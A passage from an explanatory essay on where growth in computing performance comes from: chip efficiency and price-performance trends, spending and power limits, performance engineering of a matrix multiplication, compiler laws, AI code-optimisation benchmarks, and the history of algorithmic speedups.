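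The small factor for manufacturing is the most debatable. Nvidia's *Heeding Huang's Law* repeats it, attributing only a 2.5-fold gain to the move from the 28-nanometre to the 5-nanometre generation. But *Programmable Accelerators* (Pellauer, 2024), another set of Nvidia slides, shows the number of transistors on the company's largest chips rising 7.6-fold, from 7.1 billion in 2014 to 54.2 billion in 2020. Nvidia used many of those transistors for the matrix circuits that Dally counts under richer instructions.

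Performance had risen 317-fold by 2020. Dividing that by 7.6 for the full increase in the number of transistors, 16 for shorter numbers and 2 for skipped zeros leaves a factor of 1.3 for everything else, including the instructions. Dally's split is reasonable if energy was the main constraint, and this one is reasonable if space on the chip was. Dally's factor of 2.5 for transistors doesn't mean that Nvidia could have done nearly as well with 2012 transistors.

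On either count, shorter numbers were a very large part of the gain. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* reports growth of 36% a year when the format is held at 16 bits, which is 22-fold in a decade instead of 1,000-fold. The step from the H100 to the B200 was a fivefold gain. In Dally's breakdown, 4-bit numbers contributed a factor of 2, the second piece of silicon another factor of 2, and manufacturing a factor of only 1.2.

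Dally expects hardware to become about ten times more efficient, or 3.3 doublings, by using better number formats, skipping more zeros and moving less data. Efficiency rose 1,250-fold in the twelve years to 2024, or 10.3 doublings, so at the same pace the next tenfold gain would take about four years. A tiny Nvidia test chip provides some support for his estimate. With half of its inputs zero, it managed 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per joule, which is within a factor of 50 of the ceiling that Ho and colleagues estimated for ordinary silicon. But it reached that efficiency at its lowest voltage, where chips run slowly. Its clock ranges from 152 to 1,760 megahertz, so running near the bottom of that range would take up to 12 times as much silicon for the same work.

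### The accelerator wall

*The Accelerator Wall* (Fuchs and Wentzlaff, 2019) gives much less optimistic evidence. It examines how much of the improvement in accelerators, which are specialised chips, came from better transistors alone. Fuchs and Wentzlaff used the datasheets of 1,612 general-purpose processors and 1,001 GPUs to build a model that predicts a chip's physical potential from its size, generation, clock speed and power. They then divided each chip's measured improvement by the improvement in its physical potential. The result is the return to specialisation, a measure of how well the designers used the transistors they had.

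For chips that mine Bitcoin, performance per square millimetre rose 510-fold in under four years. Physical improvements to the chips account for a factor of 307, and better design for a factor of only 1.7. Results were similar for other mature tasks.

| Task | Measured gain | Return to specialisation | Projected further gain in speed | Projected further gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video decoding | 64 | Below 1 | 3 to 130 | 1.2 to 14 |
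| Game graphics on GPUs | 13 to 16 | 1.0 to 1.6 | 1.4 to 2.5 | 1.4 to 1.7 |
| Image recognition on reprogrammable chips | 22.5 | Up to 6 | 2.1 to 3.4 | 2.7 to 3.5 |
| Bitcoin mining | 510 | 1.7 | 2 to 20 | 1.4 to 5 |

Moving a task to a specialised chip gives a large one-time gain. Bitcoin miners gained roughly a thousandfold over a general-purpose processor when they switched, and after that they depended on better transistors for further gains. Fuchs and Wentzlaff also argue from theory that there are only so many ways to lay out a fixed calculation in hardware. A designer can divide the calculation among more circuits only as far as its steps are independent. The extreme alternative is to store every answer in a table, but for two 32-bit inputs that table would need 2⁶⁴ entries.

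The projections deserve less confidence than the measurements. They assume that transistors stop improving at the 5-nanometre generation, which the industry has already passed. They also depend heavily on whether one extends the data with a straight line or a logarithmic curve, which is why the projection for video ranges from 3 to 130. Image recognition, the newest field, had the highest return, but on only four years of data. Nvidia's record since then is consistent with high returns in a new field, because AI was a young use for GPUs with large savings still to find. The study predicts that returns for AI chips will shrink as the field matures. The savings from number formats are now exhausted and those from instruction overhead nearly so, as one would expect if the prediction is right.

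Yu and Wentzlaff (2026), in *Area Bloating and the Future of Specialization*, calculate that to keep accelerators improving at the old pace over the next eight generations of manufacturing, chips would need at least 78 times the area and cost at least 117 times as much to make, an increase in cost of about 80% per generation. Stacking could provide the area but would not offset the higher cost. With a limited number of layers, liquid cooling could keep all of the silicon switched on, a more hopeful result than the usual calculations of dark silicon give.

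### What a dollar and a joule buy

Computation has kept getting cheaper so far. Epoch AI divided the total computing power of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by what buyers paid for them. It found that performance per dollar grew 49% a year after inflation, doubling every 1.7 years. The measure multiplies operations per second by the length of the numbers, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't count as an improvement.

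Three years is a short record, though, and the 90% confidence interval for annual growth runs from 36% to 66%. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly 100% a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. Since the early 2010s, performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years, growing 32% a year.

Chip prices also include profit. Google's TPU v6e gives nearly six times as much performance per dollar as an H100, partly because Google designs the chip itself and pays only its manufacturing partners, while an H100 buyer also pays Nvidia's profit margin. Competition could therefore make computation cheaper for a while without any technical progress.

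Estimates of growth in energy efficiency range from 29% to 40% a year. An Epoch AI overview gives both 40% a year and a doubling time of 2.7 years, but doubling in 2.7 years means growing 29% a year. According to the same overview, the B200 does three times as much computation per watt as the A100, which came out four years earlier, so efficiency grew 32% a year between them. For complete AI supercomputers, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found growth of 34% a year, almost all of it from better chips.

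All these figures are based on the speeds in manufacturers' specifications, and real programs can do better or worse. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power had grown 2.6-fold.

### Growth by buying more machines

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. This is much faster than Moore's law ever was, but slower than the sixfold growth of 2023. Growth shows signs of slowing further, but Epoch AI does not find them statistically significant and suggests they may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The world's total stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the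 computing power of 1.5 million H100s.

If sales of computing power grow 2.5-fold a year and performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold, spending must grow 2.5 / 1.49 = 1.68-fold. Spending then contributes 0.75 doublings a year and better chips contribute 0.57, so spending accounts for a little over half of the growth. This is approximate because the two growth rates use slightly different measures of computing power and cover different periods.

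One can check it by adding up the quarterly spending in Epoch AI's price-performance data, in 2025 dollars.

| | Spending on AI chips | Growth in spending | Growth in performance per dollar | Growth in computing power bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $39 billion | | | |
| 2024 | $120 billion | 3.1-fold | 1.23-fold | 3.8-fold |
| 2025 | $196 billion | 1.63-fold | 1.91-fold | 3.1-fold |

Higher spending accounted for most of the growth in 2024, while better chips contributed slightly more than spending in 2025. Counting only 8-bit operations gives growth of 2.7-fold in 2025 instead of 3.1. The growth of the largest single machines has a similar mix of causes. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* attributes their growth of about 2.5-fold a year equally to more chips and better chips, with each contributing 1.6-fold. Their hardware cost rose 1.9-fold a year, and the leading machine's reached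 $7 billion in March 2025. At that rate, the leading machine of mid-2030 would cost about $200 billion.

An individual company's computing power can grow faster than the total if the company takes a larger share. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. The computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, partly because training runs have become longer. Neither can grow faster than the supply of chips indefinitely.

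### Money, electricity and memory

Large technology companies used to pay for their data centres out of current earnings, but that is ending, and further growth at the current pace depends on lenders and investors. In June 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking had already risen from 0.7% to 1.4% of US output.

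Sources disagree about whether investors will hold back. The Information describes capital as the primary bottleneck, and reports an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that capital will not be the primary bottleneck in the near term, citing Anthropic's expansion. Anthropic's annual rate of spending on computing rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $40 billion by the third quarter of 2026. Investors have therefore been willing to finance very fast growth, but one successful company is weak evidence about the whole industry.

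Demand for electricity grows with spending. Chips have become more efficient at about the same rate as they have become cheaper, so a dollar's worth of chips uses about as much power as before. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* calculates that the AI chips it tracks would draw over 10 gigawatts, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* adds that a data centre uses roughly twice as much power as the chips inside it. The power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. A one-gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so a shortage of power can delay growth even when there is money for it.

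Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in March 2026 that the tightest limits on chip production in 2025 were memory and the advanced packaging that joins it to processors, not the processors themselves. Only three companies make most high-bandwidth memory, and an executive at one of them, Micron, called the shortage the worst mismatch between supply and demand in his 25 years in the industry. The same companies supply memory for phones, cars and game consoles, and AI demand raised prices in those markets too. In November 2026 AI companies still wanted more chips than they could buy.

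New factories can end a memory shortage, but Stanford University notes that memory's cost per bit has improved only modestly, because the three-dimensional structures that hold more data are expensive to make. High-bandwidth memory is already the most expensive part of an AI chip. If processors keep getting cheaper and memory does not, memory will make up a growing share of the price, and performance per dollar will grow more slowly.

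### How many doublings spending can still supply

Suppose the world's capital spending on AI is now $1 trillion a year, including chips, buildings and power equipment. World output is roughly $120 trillion, so AI would take about 0.8% of it. If spending grows 1.68-fold a year, it doubles every 16 months. The table shows how soon it would reach various shares of today's output. If spending is now only half as large, reaching each share takes one more doubling, or 16 more months.

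| Share of world output | Spending per year | Doublings left | Years at the present pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $2.4 trillion | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 5% | $6 trillion | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| 10% | $12 trillion | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 25% | $30 trillion | 4.9 | 6.6 |

The last row is close to everything the world invests, including houses, roads and factories, so spending could not reach that level in practice. Even 5% would be about a fifth of all investment. At Huang's price, that 5% would pay for 120 gigawatts of new data centres every year, while the world's power stations generate about 3,500 gigawatts on average. Spending can therefore probably double only two or three more times from $1 trillion, and at the present pace it would reach that limit by about 2030.

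Ordinary economic growth hardly changes this. If world output grows 3% a year, spending reaches 5% of it after 3.7 years instead of 3.5. A large increase in output from AI would raise every ceiling in the table, but it would have to come soon.

Once spending grows no faster than the economy, sales of computing power can grow only slightly faster than performance per dollar. Sales now double every nine months. They would double every 1.7 years if performance per dollar kept improving at its recent rate of 49% a year, or every 2.5 years at the longer-run rate of 32%. Growth would still be exponential for as long as chips kept getting cheaper. To keep effective compute growing as fast as before, even at the 49% rate, algorithms would have to contribute a factor of about 1.7 every year on top of the progress they already make.

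## Making existing programs run faster

Most programs use only a small fraction of the computing power of the machines they run on. Performance engineering means rewriting a program to run faster on the same hardware without changing what it computes. In the best-known example, this made a program more than 50,000 times as fast. Hardware improving at the pace of Moore's law would take about three decades to produce the same speedup, but rewriting can produce it only once for each program.

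The example comes from *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*. Its title reverses that of the physicist Richard Feynman's 1959 talk about making things smaller, *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*. The paper's argument starts from programmers' habit of putting ease of writing ahead of speed. Leiserson told MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2020) that they could do this because miniaturisation had made chips faster so reliably. Decades of that habit left a lot of waste in software for performance engineers to remove.

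### Multiplying two matrices

The task is to multiply two matrices (tables of numbers), each with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. For each entry of the result, the computer multiplies the numbers in a row of the first matrix by the matching numbers in a column of the second, then adds up the products. The whole task takes 2 × 4,096³ operations, or about 137 billion.

According to Mytton's *Paper notes*, the published paper gives a 47-fold speed-up for switching from Python to C, and 62,806-fold for all the steps together. Schardl (2024), a co-author of that paper, lists the timings from a separate run in *Writing Fast Task-Parallel Code Using OpenCilk*, which MIT uses to teach performance engineering. The steps differ a little, and the total speed-up is 53,292-fold. The machine had 18 processor cores and a peak speed of 836 billion operations a second.

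| Version | Running time (seconds) | Gain from this step | Total gain | Share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | | 1 | 0.001% |
| Java | 2,387 | 8.8 | 9 | 0.007% |
| C | 1,156 | 2.1 | 18 | 0.014% |
| Loops reordered | 178 | 6.5 | 118 | 0.09% |
| Compiler optimisation switched on | 54.6 | 3.3 | 385 | 0.3% |
| Work split among 18 cores | 3.04 | 18 | 6,921 | 5.4% |
| Matrices divided into blocks | 1.30 | 2.3 | 16,197 | 13% |
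| Vector instructions chosen by the compiler | 0.70 | 1.9 | 30,272 | 23% |
| Vector instructions chosen by hand | 0.39 | 1.8 | 53,292 | 42% |

Python is slow because it relies on an interpreter, a program that reads each statement, works out what it means and carries it out (Chen, 2025, *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*). The interpreter repeats all three steps every time it reaches a statement, and it reaches the innermost statement of the matrix multiplication program 69 billion times. A C compiler translates the whole program into processor instructions beforehand. Java falls in between, because it starts with an interpreter and compiles the most frequently used parts as the program runs.

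Reordering the loops changes only the sequence in which the program reads memory. A processor fetches memory in blocks of 64 bytes, enough for eight of these numbers, and keeps recent blocks in a small, fast memory called a cache. C stores a matrix row by row. The original loop order moves down a column of the second matrix, so the program uses one number from a block and then needs a different block. The better order moves along a row and uses all eight, which cut the share of memory accesses that missed the cache from 7.7% to 1.0%. The worst possible order took 3,057 seconds, slower than the Java version.

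Switching on the compiler's optimisation only requires changing its settings. Splitting the work among 18 cores was almost as easy, because each row of the result can be computed independently, but Schardl warns that it is rarely this easy. Amdahl's law limits most programs to a much smaller speedup.

Dividing the matrices into blocks lets the processor reuse the numbers already in its cache. Computing one row of the result, or 4,096 entries, takes 16.8 million memory accesses, because the program has to read the entire second matrix. Computing a 64-by-64 block, which also has 4,096 entries, takes only 528,384 accesses, about 32 times fewer. The last step is to use vector instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once. The compiler finds some places to use them, but a programmer can use them better by writing them by hand.

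All nine versions do the same 137 billion operations. The later ones spend less time interpreting code and waiting for memory, and use circuits that the Python version left idle. Algorithms that need fewer operations are a separate source of growth.

### A gain that can be made once

A 62,806-fold gain is 15.9 doublings, and a 53,292-fold gain is 15.7. At the pace of Moore's law, either would take about 32 years. This comparison measures the size of the gain but doesn't show that such gains can continue. The final version takes 0.39 seconds to do 137 billion operations, which the machine could do in 0.16 seconds at its peak speed. Performance engineering could therefore make the program at most another 2.4 times faster on that machine, or 1.3 doublings, however much programmers learn.

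The room for improvement is therefore limited, and programmers can use it up quickly or slowly. If they spread 16 doublings evenly over 32 years, speed would grow exponentially at Moore's pace, doubling every two years, and then stop growing. If they fit the same doublings into ten years, speed would double every seven and a half months and then stop growing. Most programs have room for fewer than 16 doublings.

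| Available speed-up | Doublings | Years of growth at Moore's pace |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 7 |
| 100-fold | 6.6 | 13 |
| 1,000-fold | 10 | 20 |
| 62,806-fold | 15.9 | 32 |

New hardware can add to the stock of speedups available from rewriting code. Schardl (2023), in *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication*, timed the multiplication again on a newer machine with 48 cores and a peak speed 5.5 times as high. A version that left the vector instructions to the compiler took 0.82 seconds, slightly longer than the 0.70 seconds on the older machine, and reached less than 4% of the peak. A version with hand-written vector instructions took 0.052 seconds and reached 58% of the peak. Programmers had to rewrite their code to benefit from the newer machine's extra speed. If hardware stops improving, it will stop adding to the stock, so performance engineering partly depends on the better chips it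 would need to replace.

### How much ordinary software could gain

Matrix multiplication in plain Python is an extreme case. PyPy's *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018) describes Python as completely unsuited to the problem and says to expect exaggerated results. Few people would write the slow version, because they can call a library that experts have already tuned. Intel's library did the same multiplication in 0.41 seconds, and Schardl later found that it needs only about 0.30 seconds when a program calls it repeatedly. Anyone who uses such a library already has nearly all of the speedup.

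Training an AI model consists largely of matrix multiplication, and AI companies already use tuned code for it. In Schardl's tests, the best code reached between 40% and 60% of the processors' peak speed. If AI companies do about as well on their own chips, performance engineering can make their matrix multiplication only about twice as fast.

Programs made of many layers of reused code probably have more to gain. In IEEE Spectrum, Leiserson, Schardl and Thompson give the example of a developer who needs a program that recognises a spoken "yes" or "no" and adapts one that recognises thousands of words, because that is quicker than writing a new one. If each such shortcut is 80% as efficient as a custom solution, a program with twenty of them stacked runs at 0.8²⁰, or 1.2%, of its possible speed, which makes it 87 times slower than it could be. These numbers are invented to illustrate how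 modest losses multiply.

*SWE-Opt* (Sarıkayak, Ghonim and colleagues, 2026) collects 102 improvements that expert programmers had made to three widely used Python libraries for data analysis. The experts made the code 15.5 times as fast on average, or about four doublings, and the median change involved only 40 lines. This average is too high for software in general, because the sample contains only changes that the libraries' developers had labelled as performance improvements, and a few very large speed-ups can dominate an arithmetic mean. Each speed-up also applies to a single operation, so a whole program gains less (Amdahl's law).

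A gain of 10- to 100-fold, or three to seven doublings, therefore seems a reasonable guess for layered software in slow languages, and well-tuned software could gain much less. Much of the possible gain may never be worth the cost. Rewriting old programs takes a lot of skilled labour, and Leiserson, Schardl and Thompson acknowledge that a company may not know the benefit until it has paid for the work. Google and Amazon can justify the work because a small saving across their data centres is worth a lot of money, but a firm whose program runs for a minute a day usually can't. These differences help to explain why *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* predicts uneven and sporadic gains.

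### Proebsting's law and Wirth's law

Compilers could in principle make all programs faster without anyone rewriting them. In 1998 the compiler researcher Todd Proebsting estimated that advances in compilers double the speed of programs every 18 years, which is now known as Proebsting's law. He assumed that a compiler's optimisations make a program run about four times as fast, which is two doublings, and that researchers had needed 36 years to achieve this. The estimate was partly a joke, and he chose the numbers to give 18 years in place of the 18 months often quoted for Moore's law.

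Scott (2001), in *On Proebsting's Law*, tested the law with a standard set of programs on a 600-megahertz workstation. Compiler optimisation made programs that mostly handle whole numbers 3.3 times as fast on average, and scientific programs 8.1 times as fast. Spread over the 45 years since compiler research began, these gains imply that speed doubled about every 26 years for the first group and every 15 years for the second. The test may understate progress, because Scott's "unoptimised" code already benefited from some compiler research. The figure for scientific programs is also less reliable, because their unoptimised code came from a different compiler. But even if these figures were far off, compilers would still have improved much more slowly than hardware, which Scott puts at 60% a year.

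A blog post with the same title, *On Proebsting's Law* (2022), compares the 2010 and 2020 versions of the LLVM compiler. The newer version took twice as long to compile a graphics library, and most of its code ran 10 to 20% faster. Proebsting's law would predict about 50%. The post suggests, not very seriously, changing the law's doubling time to 50 years. The post's author had already tuned the library by hand, which left less for a compiler to improve, so the result is weak evidence about carelessly written programs. Compilers can still miss large speedups. On Schardl's newer machine, hand-written vector instructions ran 16 times as fast as the compiler's best attempt.

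Wirth's law is the more pessimistic observation that software gets slower faster than hardware gets faster. Niklaus Wirth, who designed the programming language Pascal, popularised it in 1995. It is hard to test because a new version of a program usually does more than the old one, and the extra running time may come from useful features.

According to the National Academies' *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), companies chose languages such as Java and Python to make software more correct and more capable, and Moore's law hid the resulting slowdown. Emery Berger, a computer scientist writing for SIGARCH, a society of computer architects, notes that an integer takes up 24 bytes in Python instead of the usual 4. Such inefficiencies cancel the gains from hardware only if they accumulate fast enough. Twenty layers of software, each running at 80% efficiency, would together undo about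 6.4 doublings in speed. If programmers added those layers over 20 years, while Moore's law supplied ten doublings, programs would still end up about 12 times as fast. Programmers would have to add about 31 layers in that time to cancel the whole gain.

Programming can become easier without making software slower. The National Academies point out that the first move away from hand-written machine instructions made programs faster, because compilers handled the details better than most programmers. JavaScript, the language of web pages, also became much faster after Google, Microsoft and Mozilla spent, by Berger's estimate, millions of developer hours on it. Python has been harder to speed up, and its fast compiler, PyPy, often makes programs only about twice as fast.

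Wirth's law and the argument for room at the Top are about the same waste. Programmers can now remove the inefficient layers they added while chips improved. Doing so recovers speed that earlier hardware had already provided, mostly with techniques that experts have long known. A large speed-up from performance engineering is therefore weak evidence that programming knowledge is growing exponentially.

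### AI systems that optimise code

AI could make it cheap enough to speed up the many programs that don't justify an expert's time. In tests from 2025 and the first half of 2026, AI systems often improved code but usually fell well short of experts. *Do AI Models Dream of Faster Code?* (2025) found that most of the working changes AI models proposed made real software faster, though often by less than the developers' own solution. The models did significantly worse without a description of the problem or the code used to measure it.

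*SWE-fficiency* (2025) set AI agents 498 tasks from nine software libraries. Each agent received the whole codebase and an example of something that ran slowly, and had to find the cause and fix it without breaking anything. On average, the agents achieved less than 0.23 times the experts' speed-up. At that rate, if an expert made the code ten times as fast, an agent would make it about 2.3 times as fast. The agents had trouble finding the slow part and working out how different functions affected one another.

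Sarıkayak and colleagues tested six AI models on the 102 tasks in *SWE-Opt* and found that speed-ups were rare and inconsistent. They then let three of the models explore the code and revise their work over up to 50 steps. More of the changes were correct, but the code did not get faster, possibly because the models had no access to the performance tests. The models tested, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are well behind the best models of late 2026, so these results are a poor guide to what AI can do now.

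AI has also improved code that experts had already tuned, including kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on GPUs and other AI chips. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that its coding agent AlphaEvolve had made a matrix-multiplication kernel 23% faster, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. AlphaEvolve also made a GPU kernel for another common step in AI models up to 32.5% faster. These gains save a lot of money at Google's scale, but each is less than half a doubling, as expected for code that was already close to the hardware's limit.

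Better AI would use up the available speedups sooner without raising the limit on speed. Suppose AI systems made all layered software 100 times as fast within five years. Its speed would double every nine months, much faster than under Moore's law, and then stop improving unless the hardware or the algorithms did. AI can also add waste, and Sarıkayak and colleagues warn that inefficient AI-written code can quickly pile up as "performance debt". Later optimisation would then have more waste to remove, but the software's maximum speed would be no higher.

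## Better algorithms for well-defined problems

Performance engineering stops helping once a program keeps the hardware fully busy. A better algorithm can still make the program faster, because it reaches the same answer in fewer steps. On large problems, a single discovery can bring as much speedup as thirty years of Moore's law. But this progress comes in jumps, and for at least about half of the important textbook problems, researchers already have an algorithm that nobody can improve by more than a constant factor.

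### How step counts grow

Suppose a program has to put n names in alphabetical order. Insertion sort takes the names one at a time and compares each with the names already in order until it finds the right place. In the worst case, this takes about n²/2 comparisons. Merge sort starts with n separate names and merges them into sorted pairs, then merges the pairs into fours, and so on. Each round takes at most n comparisons. The sorted pieces double in length every round, so there are about log₂ n rounds and n log₂ n comparisons in all.

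Computer scientists usually drop constants such as the ½ and speak of an n² method and an n log n method. For 1,000 names, n² is 1 million and n log₂ n is about 10,000, so the better method gives a 100-fold gain, or 6.6 doublings. For 1,000,000 names, the two counts are 1 trillion and 20 million, for a 50,000-fold gain, or 15.6 doublings. At Moore's pace, hardware would need 13 years to match the first gain and 31 years to match the second.

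The table shows how long various methods would take on a computer that does a billion steps a second.

| Steps | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 0.1 microseconds | 1 microsecond | 1 millisecond |
| n log₂ n | 0.7 microseconds | 10 microseconds | 20 milliseconds |
| n² | 10 microseconds | 1 millisecond | 17 minutes |
| n³ | 1 millisecond | 1 second | 32 years |
| 2ⁿ | 40 trillion years | far longer | far longer |

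Faster chips barely help with the last row. If a method takes 2ⁿ steps, a computer twice as fast can handle only one more item in the same time. If it takes n log n steps, the faster computer can handle nearly twice as many.

The gain from a better algorithm depends on the problem size n, so it also depends indirectly on hardware. People with faster machines take on bigger problems, which makes old discoveries more valuable. If hardware stalls and problems stop growing, that part of the gain stops growing too.

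Such gains arrive unevenly, as they did for the maximum subarray problem. The task is to find the unbroken stretch with the largest sum in a list of positive and negative numbers, such as a firm's daily profits and losses. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) traces the problem's history. Ulf Grenander posed it in 1977 and solved it by brute force, adding up every possible stretch. Three improvements followed within five years. The last, Kadane's algorithm, reads the list once, keeping a running sum and restarting from zero whenever the sum turns negative.

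| Method | Steps | Gain at n = 1,000 | Gain at n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force (1977) | n³ | 1 | 1 |
| Grenander | n² | 1,000 | 1 million |
| Shamos (1978) | n log n | 100,000 | 50 billion |
| Kadane (1982) | n | 1 million | 1 trillion |

For a million numbers, that is 40 doublings in five years. There have been none since, and no more of this kind are possible, because a correct method has to read all n numbers. Averaged over the 44 years from 1977 to 2021, the gain is 87% a year, which looks much better than Moore's law even though all of it came in the first five years.

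### How often algorithms have beaten hardware

In 2010 a council of scientists advising the US president wrote that in many areas gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors. Sherry and Thompson object that the council's evidence came only from programs for linear optimisation. For a broader picture, they went through 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers and identified 113 families of algorithms, each a set of methods for the same problem. They counted a new method as an improvement only if its worst-case number of steps grew more slowly with n.

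By that standard, families averaged only 1.44 improvements after their first algorithm. Sherry and Thompson converted each family's total gain into an average yearly rate, then compared that rate with the growth in processor performance from 1978 to 2017.

| Problem size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
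| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

The median algorithm family improves faster than hardware only once the problem size reaches about a trillion. Just under half of the families improved little or not at all, even on large problems. But 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, because someone replaced an exponential method with a much faster one. In 1971, for example, Donald Knuth reduced the time needed to build an optimal binary search tree (a structure for looking things up quickly) from exponential to n³. Hu and Tucker reduced it to n log n in the same year.

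These rates can overstate progress because they are measured from the first published method, which was often brute force, so a large early gain can dominate the average. They can also understate it, since they leave out parallel and approximate methods and any improvement in typical rather than worst-case running time. Ignoring constant factors seems to matter little, since Sherry and Thompson found nearly the same gains when they reconstructed the full step counts for 65% of the families. Matrix multiplication is an important exception, because its theoretically fastest methods have such large constants that, as far as Sherry and Thompson know, nobody has implemented them.

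Progress has also slowed. In the 1970s researchers improved 34% of the families then known, and the share fell in later decades. Sherry and Thompson suggest that some methods had already reached their theoretical limit, that the remaining discoveries were harder to make, or that researchers had moved on to approximate methods. Whatever the cause, if knowledge of programming were growing exponentially, as premise 2 claims, we would expect the rate of improvement on a fixed set of problems to rise.

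Better algorithms can also reduce the memory a program needs. *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?* (Rome, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) examined the same families plus five more and found that nearly 80% had never improved in their use of memory. Many had no need to, since 84% of the problems have a method whose working memory grows no faster than the input. Researchers may also have neglected memory, since only 14% of the papers that introduced an algorithm analysed its memory use.

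In the 20% of families that improved, memory needs fell faster than the access speed of memory chips rose, which has been only about 3% a year since 2000. In most of these families, memory needs also fell faster than the chips' capacity grew, which was 24% a year. But for 17% of all the problems, the fastest method is not the one that needs the least memory, so a programmer has to give up some speed to save memory or use more memory to gain speed.

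### Old software on new machines

Step counts describe the worst case on an idealised computer. A more direct test of algorithmic progress is to run old and new programs on the same machine. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) collected such results and other evidence for logic problems, chess and Go, factoring, physics simulations, optimisation and machine learning. She concluded that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware. Chess programs, for example, had improved by about 50 Elo points a year for four decades, about half of it because of better hardware.

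Grace gives reasons to treat many of these estimates as optimistic. People write about problems on which progress has been fast, and some have a motive to show fast progress. Her data on physics simulations, for example, come from a report that argued for more spending on simulations. Qualities that are easy to measure may also improve faster than those that aren't. She recommends trusting competitions planned in advance over surveys done afterwards. In her data, the speed of programs for logic problems rose by only 5 to 15% a year in competitions, doubling every 5 to 14 years, but rose considerably more quickly in surveys that chose their problems in hindsight.

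The fastest progress she found was in integer programming, which means choosing whole numbers that minimise a cost while satisfying constraints. An airline assigning planes to routes faces this kind of problem. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), a paper mainly about AI training, reanalysed tests by Robert Bixby, who had timed successive commercial solvers on 1,892 real problems using the same hardware. The solvers doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years, a gain of nearly 700,000-fold, while Moore's law gave about 1,500-fold over the same period.

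Bixby designed the benchmark and was chief executive of Gurobi, which sells one of the solvers. But he stopped each run after 30,000 seconds, which made the slow early solvers look better than they were. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) gives a similar figure for software, 780,000-fold between 1991 and 2015, but puts the hardware gain at 570,000-fold, probably because that figure is for whole supercomputers, which gained processors as well as speed. Whether algorithms improved more than hardware in this field therefore depends on which hardware is used for the comparison.

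Some of the software gains came from old knowledge that programmers were slow to use. According to *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023), one new version of a solver was almost ten times as fast as the previous one. Its developers had added cutting planes, extra constraints that exclude fractional answers without excluding any whole-number ones. Ralph Gomory had published the basic idea in 1958, and a chart of the solver's progress labels the jump "Mining Theoretical Backlog". Software can therefore improve faster than knowledge does until programmers have used up the backlog.

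More recent progress has been slower. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) reports that algorithms made integer programming about 50 times as fast over those two decades, while hardware became about 20 times as fast. The algorithmic gain is a doubling every three and a half years, compared with every 13 months before. For linear programming, which allows fractional answers, algorithms made solvers only nine times as fast. The test problems differ from Bixby's, and the results vary enormously from one problem to the next. The averages also understate the progress, because the new solvers take only seconds on many problems that the old ones could not solve.

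Grace found fairly smooth improvement from year to year, while Sherry and Thompson's data show jumps. Most of the difference comes from averaging. A solver combines many techniques, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that no single one explains the gains of recent decades. Each new technique speeds up some problems a great deal and others not at all, so the average over 1,892 problems rises steadily.

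SAT, or Boolean satisfiability, is the problem of assigning true or false to the variables in a logical formula so that the whole formula is true. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) compared the effects of newer software and newer hardware on solving such problems. They ran three old solvers and three new ones on a Pentium III computer from 1999 and a Xeon machine from 2019, allowing 15 minutes for each of 200 formulas. The table gives the number of formulas solved.

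| Solver | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Average of the old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| Average of the new solvers | 94 | 191 |

New solvers on the old machine solved an average of 94 formulas, compared with 80 for old solvers on the new machine. But the two sides tied at 124 when counting every formula solved by at least one of a side's three solvers. Fichte and colleagues call the result a slight advantage for software, but warn that other formulas or solvers might give a different result. Their formulas came from competitions held in 2009 and 2012, so only the developers of the new solvers could have tuned their programs on them.

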